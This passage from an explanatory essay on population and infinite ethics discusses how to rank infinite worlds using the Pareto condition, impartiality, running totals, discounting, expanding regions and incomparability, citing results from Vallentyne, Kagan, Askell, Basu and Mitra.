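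The argument also excludes many views from the start, because its scale requires a complete ranking of all gambles. Someone who thinks two free societies of different sizes are incomparable can't say what fraction of the best feasible value either has achieved. Someone who gives no weight to creating happy people may see little loss in never settling other galaxies. According to City Journal's review, the philosopher Kieran Setiya finds it natural to think that killing 99% of humanity is almost as bad as killing everyone. On linear views, killing everyone must be far worse than killing 99% if the survivors could repopulate the world and settle the stars.

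So the argument is strongest for people who already accept something like the total view. But Moorhouse stresses that even on that view, a future worth 0.00001 on this scale could be wildly better than the world today.

### Infinite populations

The universe may be infinite, and if so, it may contain infinitely many beings. Suppose two worlds have the same infinite population, and everyone has a welfare of 1 in the first world and 2 in the second. The second world is better for everyone, but both totals are infinite, so adding up welfare doesn't rank it higher.

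Local improvements also leave an infinite total unchanged. If we save a billion lives in an infinite world, the total is infinite both before and after. If the world also contains infinitely many bad lives, it may have no total, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. The bounded function f doesn't help, since it is already at its limit when the amount of good is infinite.

The Pareto condition still implies that the world at 2 is better, because everyone is better off in it. But this condition can conflict with impartiality, on which it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. Imagine an endless row of people, numbered in both directions:

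| World | … | Person −2 | Person −1 | Person 0 | Person 1 | Person 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1s |
| Second | 0s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1s |

The second world is better for person 0 and the same for everyone else, so by the Pareto condition it is better. But giving each person in the first world the welfare of the next person to the right also produces the second world. Person 0 gets person 1's level, person −1 gets person 0's, and so on. The two worlds therefore differ only in who has which level, and impartiality implies that they are equally good.

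This can't happen in a finite row, because the person at the right-hand end would have nobody to take a level from. Most philosophers and economists who work on the problem keep the Pareto condition and weaken impartiality, so that it covers only changes in which finitely many people swap levels. The two principles are then consistent, but together they rank very few infinite worlds.

### Comparing running totals

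If people come into existence one after another, we can add up their welfare as we go. One world is better than another if its running total is ahead from some point on and its lead doesn't shrink toward zero. After n people, a world where everyone has welfare 2 has a total of 2n and a world where everyone has welfare 1 has a total of n, so the first is better. A single extra benefit also makes a world better under this rule, because its total then stays ahead by the same amount forever.

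If we compare infinite worlds by their running totals of welfare, we give up the idea that the order of births doesn't matter. Suppose a world contains infinitely many people with welfare 1 and infinitely many with welfare −1. If two good lives come before each bad one, the running total grows without limit, and the world looks better than one where everyone is at 0. If the same people live the same lives but are born in a different order, with two bad lives before each good one, the total falls without limit and the world looks worse.

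Some totals also never settle. If the levels are 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, the running total keeps switching between 1 and −1, so the rule can't rank this world against one where everyone is at 0.

Discounting can produce a finite total for an endless future. At 1% a year, a world with one unit of welfare every year has a total of 101, and a world with two has 202. But its only advantage over running totals here is that it always gives a number, and it gets that number by giving later people's welfare less weight. It also fails if infinitely many people are alive at once, unless we discount for distance in space as well. The ranking then depends on where we start measuring.

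### Expanding regions

People in an infinite space have no single natural order. In 1997, Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing the welfare inside larger and larger regions. One world is better if, as a sphere grows, its total welfare inside the sphere eventually stays higher than the other's, wherever the sphere is centred. This correctly ranks a world where everyone has a welfare of 2 above one where everyone has a welfare of 1.

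But the rule makes people's positions matter. Suppose people, each with a welfare of 1, live one light year apart along an endless line. If we move them two light years apart, a large region contains about half as many of them, so the world counts as worse even though it contains the same people with the same welfare.

We also have to decide how the region grows in time. In 1995, James Cain described a case in which immortal people are spread through endless space and start out happy, but a sphere of suffering expands forever from one point. At any time, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, but each person is happy for a limited time and then suffers forever.

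The world seems wonderful moment by moment but terrible life by life. Regions that are very wide in space and short in time contain mostly happiness, while regions that are narrow in space and long in time contain mostly suffering. The world clearly seems terrible, since it is terrible for everyone in it, but we reach that verdict by putting lives before places and times, which the expanding regions were meant to avoid.

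### Leaving infinite worlds unranked

We could instead accept that many infinite worlds are incomparable. Amanda Askell argued in 2018 that if we keep the Pareto condition, incomparability is very common. We can see why by adding a third world to the two in the table. It has entirely different people, with infinitely many at 1 and infinitely many at 0.

The first and third worlds have nobody in common, and each has infinitely many people at each level, so any reason to call one better would equally be a reason to call the other better. They are therefore either equally good or incomparable, and the same is true of the second and third. If the third were as good as both of the others, the first and second would be equally good. They can't be, because the second is better for person 0 and worse for nobody. So the third world is incomparable with at least one of them, and since it is related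 to both in the same way, it is incomparable with both.

This avoids the contradiction without giving importance to birth dates or positions. But it leaves us unable to rank many worlds with different people, even when one seems plainly better. If everyone in one infinite world has welfare 1 and entirely different people in another all have welfare 2, the Pareto condition doesn't apply. We could add a principle for that case, but a general principle that matches people between worlds would bring back the problem with rearrangements.

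We also can't expect a formula to fill all the gaps. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score for endless sequences of generations can meet both the Pareto condition and the weaker form of impartiality. Complete rankings that meet both exist in a mathematical sense, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can explicitly describe one.

The problem is smaller if our choices affect only finitely many beings. Suppose either Small or Large happens here, and everyone elsewhere in an infinite universe has the same life either way. We can then ignore the lives elsewhere, and the total view still ranks Large higher. This method works only if the effects of our choice are finite, as they would be if our descendants could reach only 20 billion galaxies and eventually died out.

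A simple linear view of value breaks down if there is any chance of creating an infinite amount of good. Any such chance, however small, has infinite expected value, so a one-in-a-trillion chance is better than the certainty of Common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone who wanted to maximise the probability of infinite value would try the most promising methods first, so additional galaxies might be worth less and less to her. But a good future would still be a narrow target, because it would have to be designed for that one unusual purpose.
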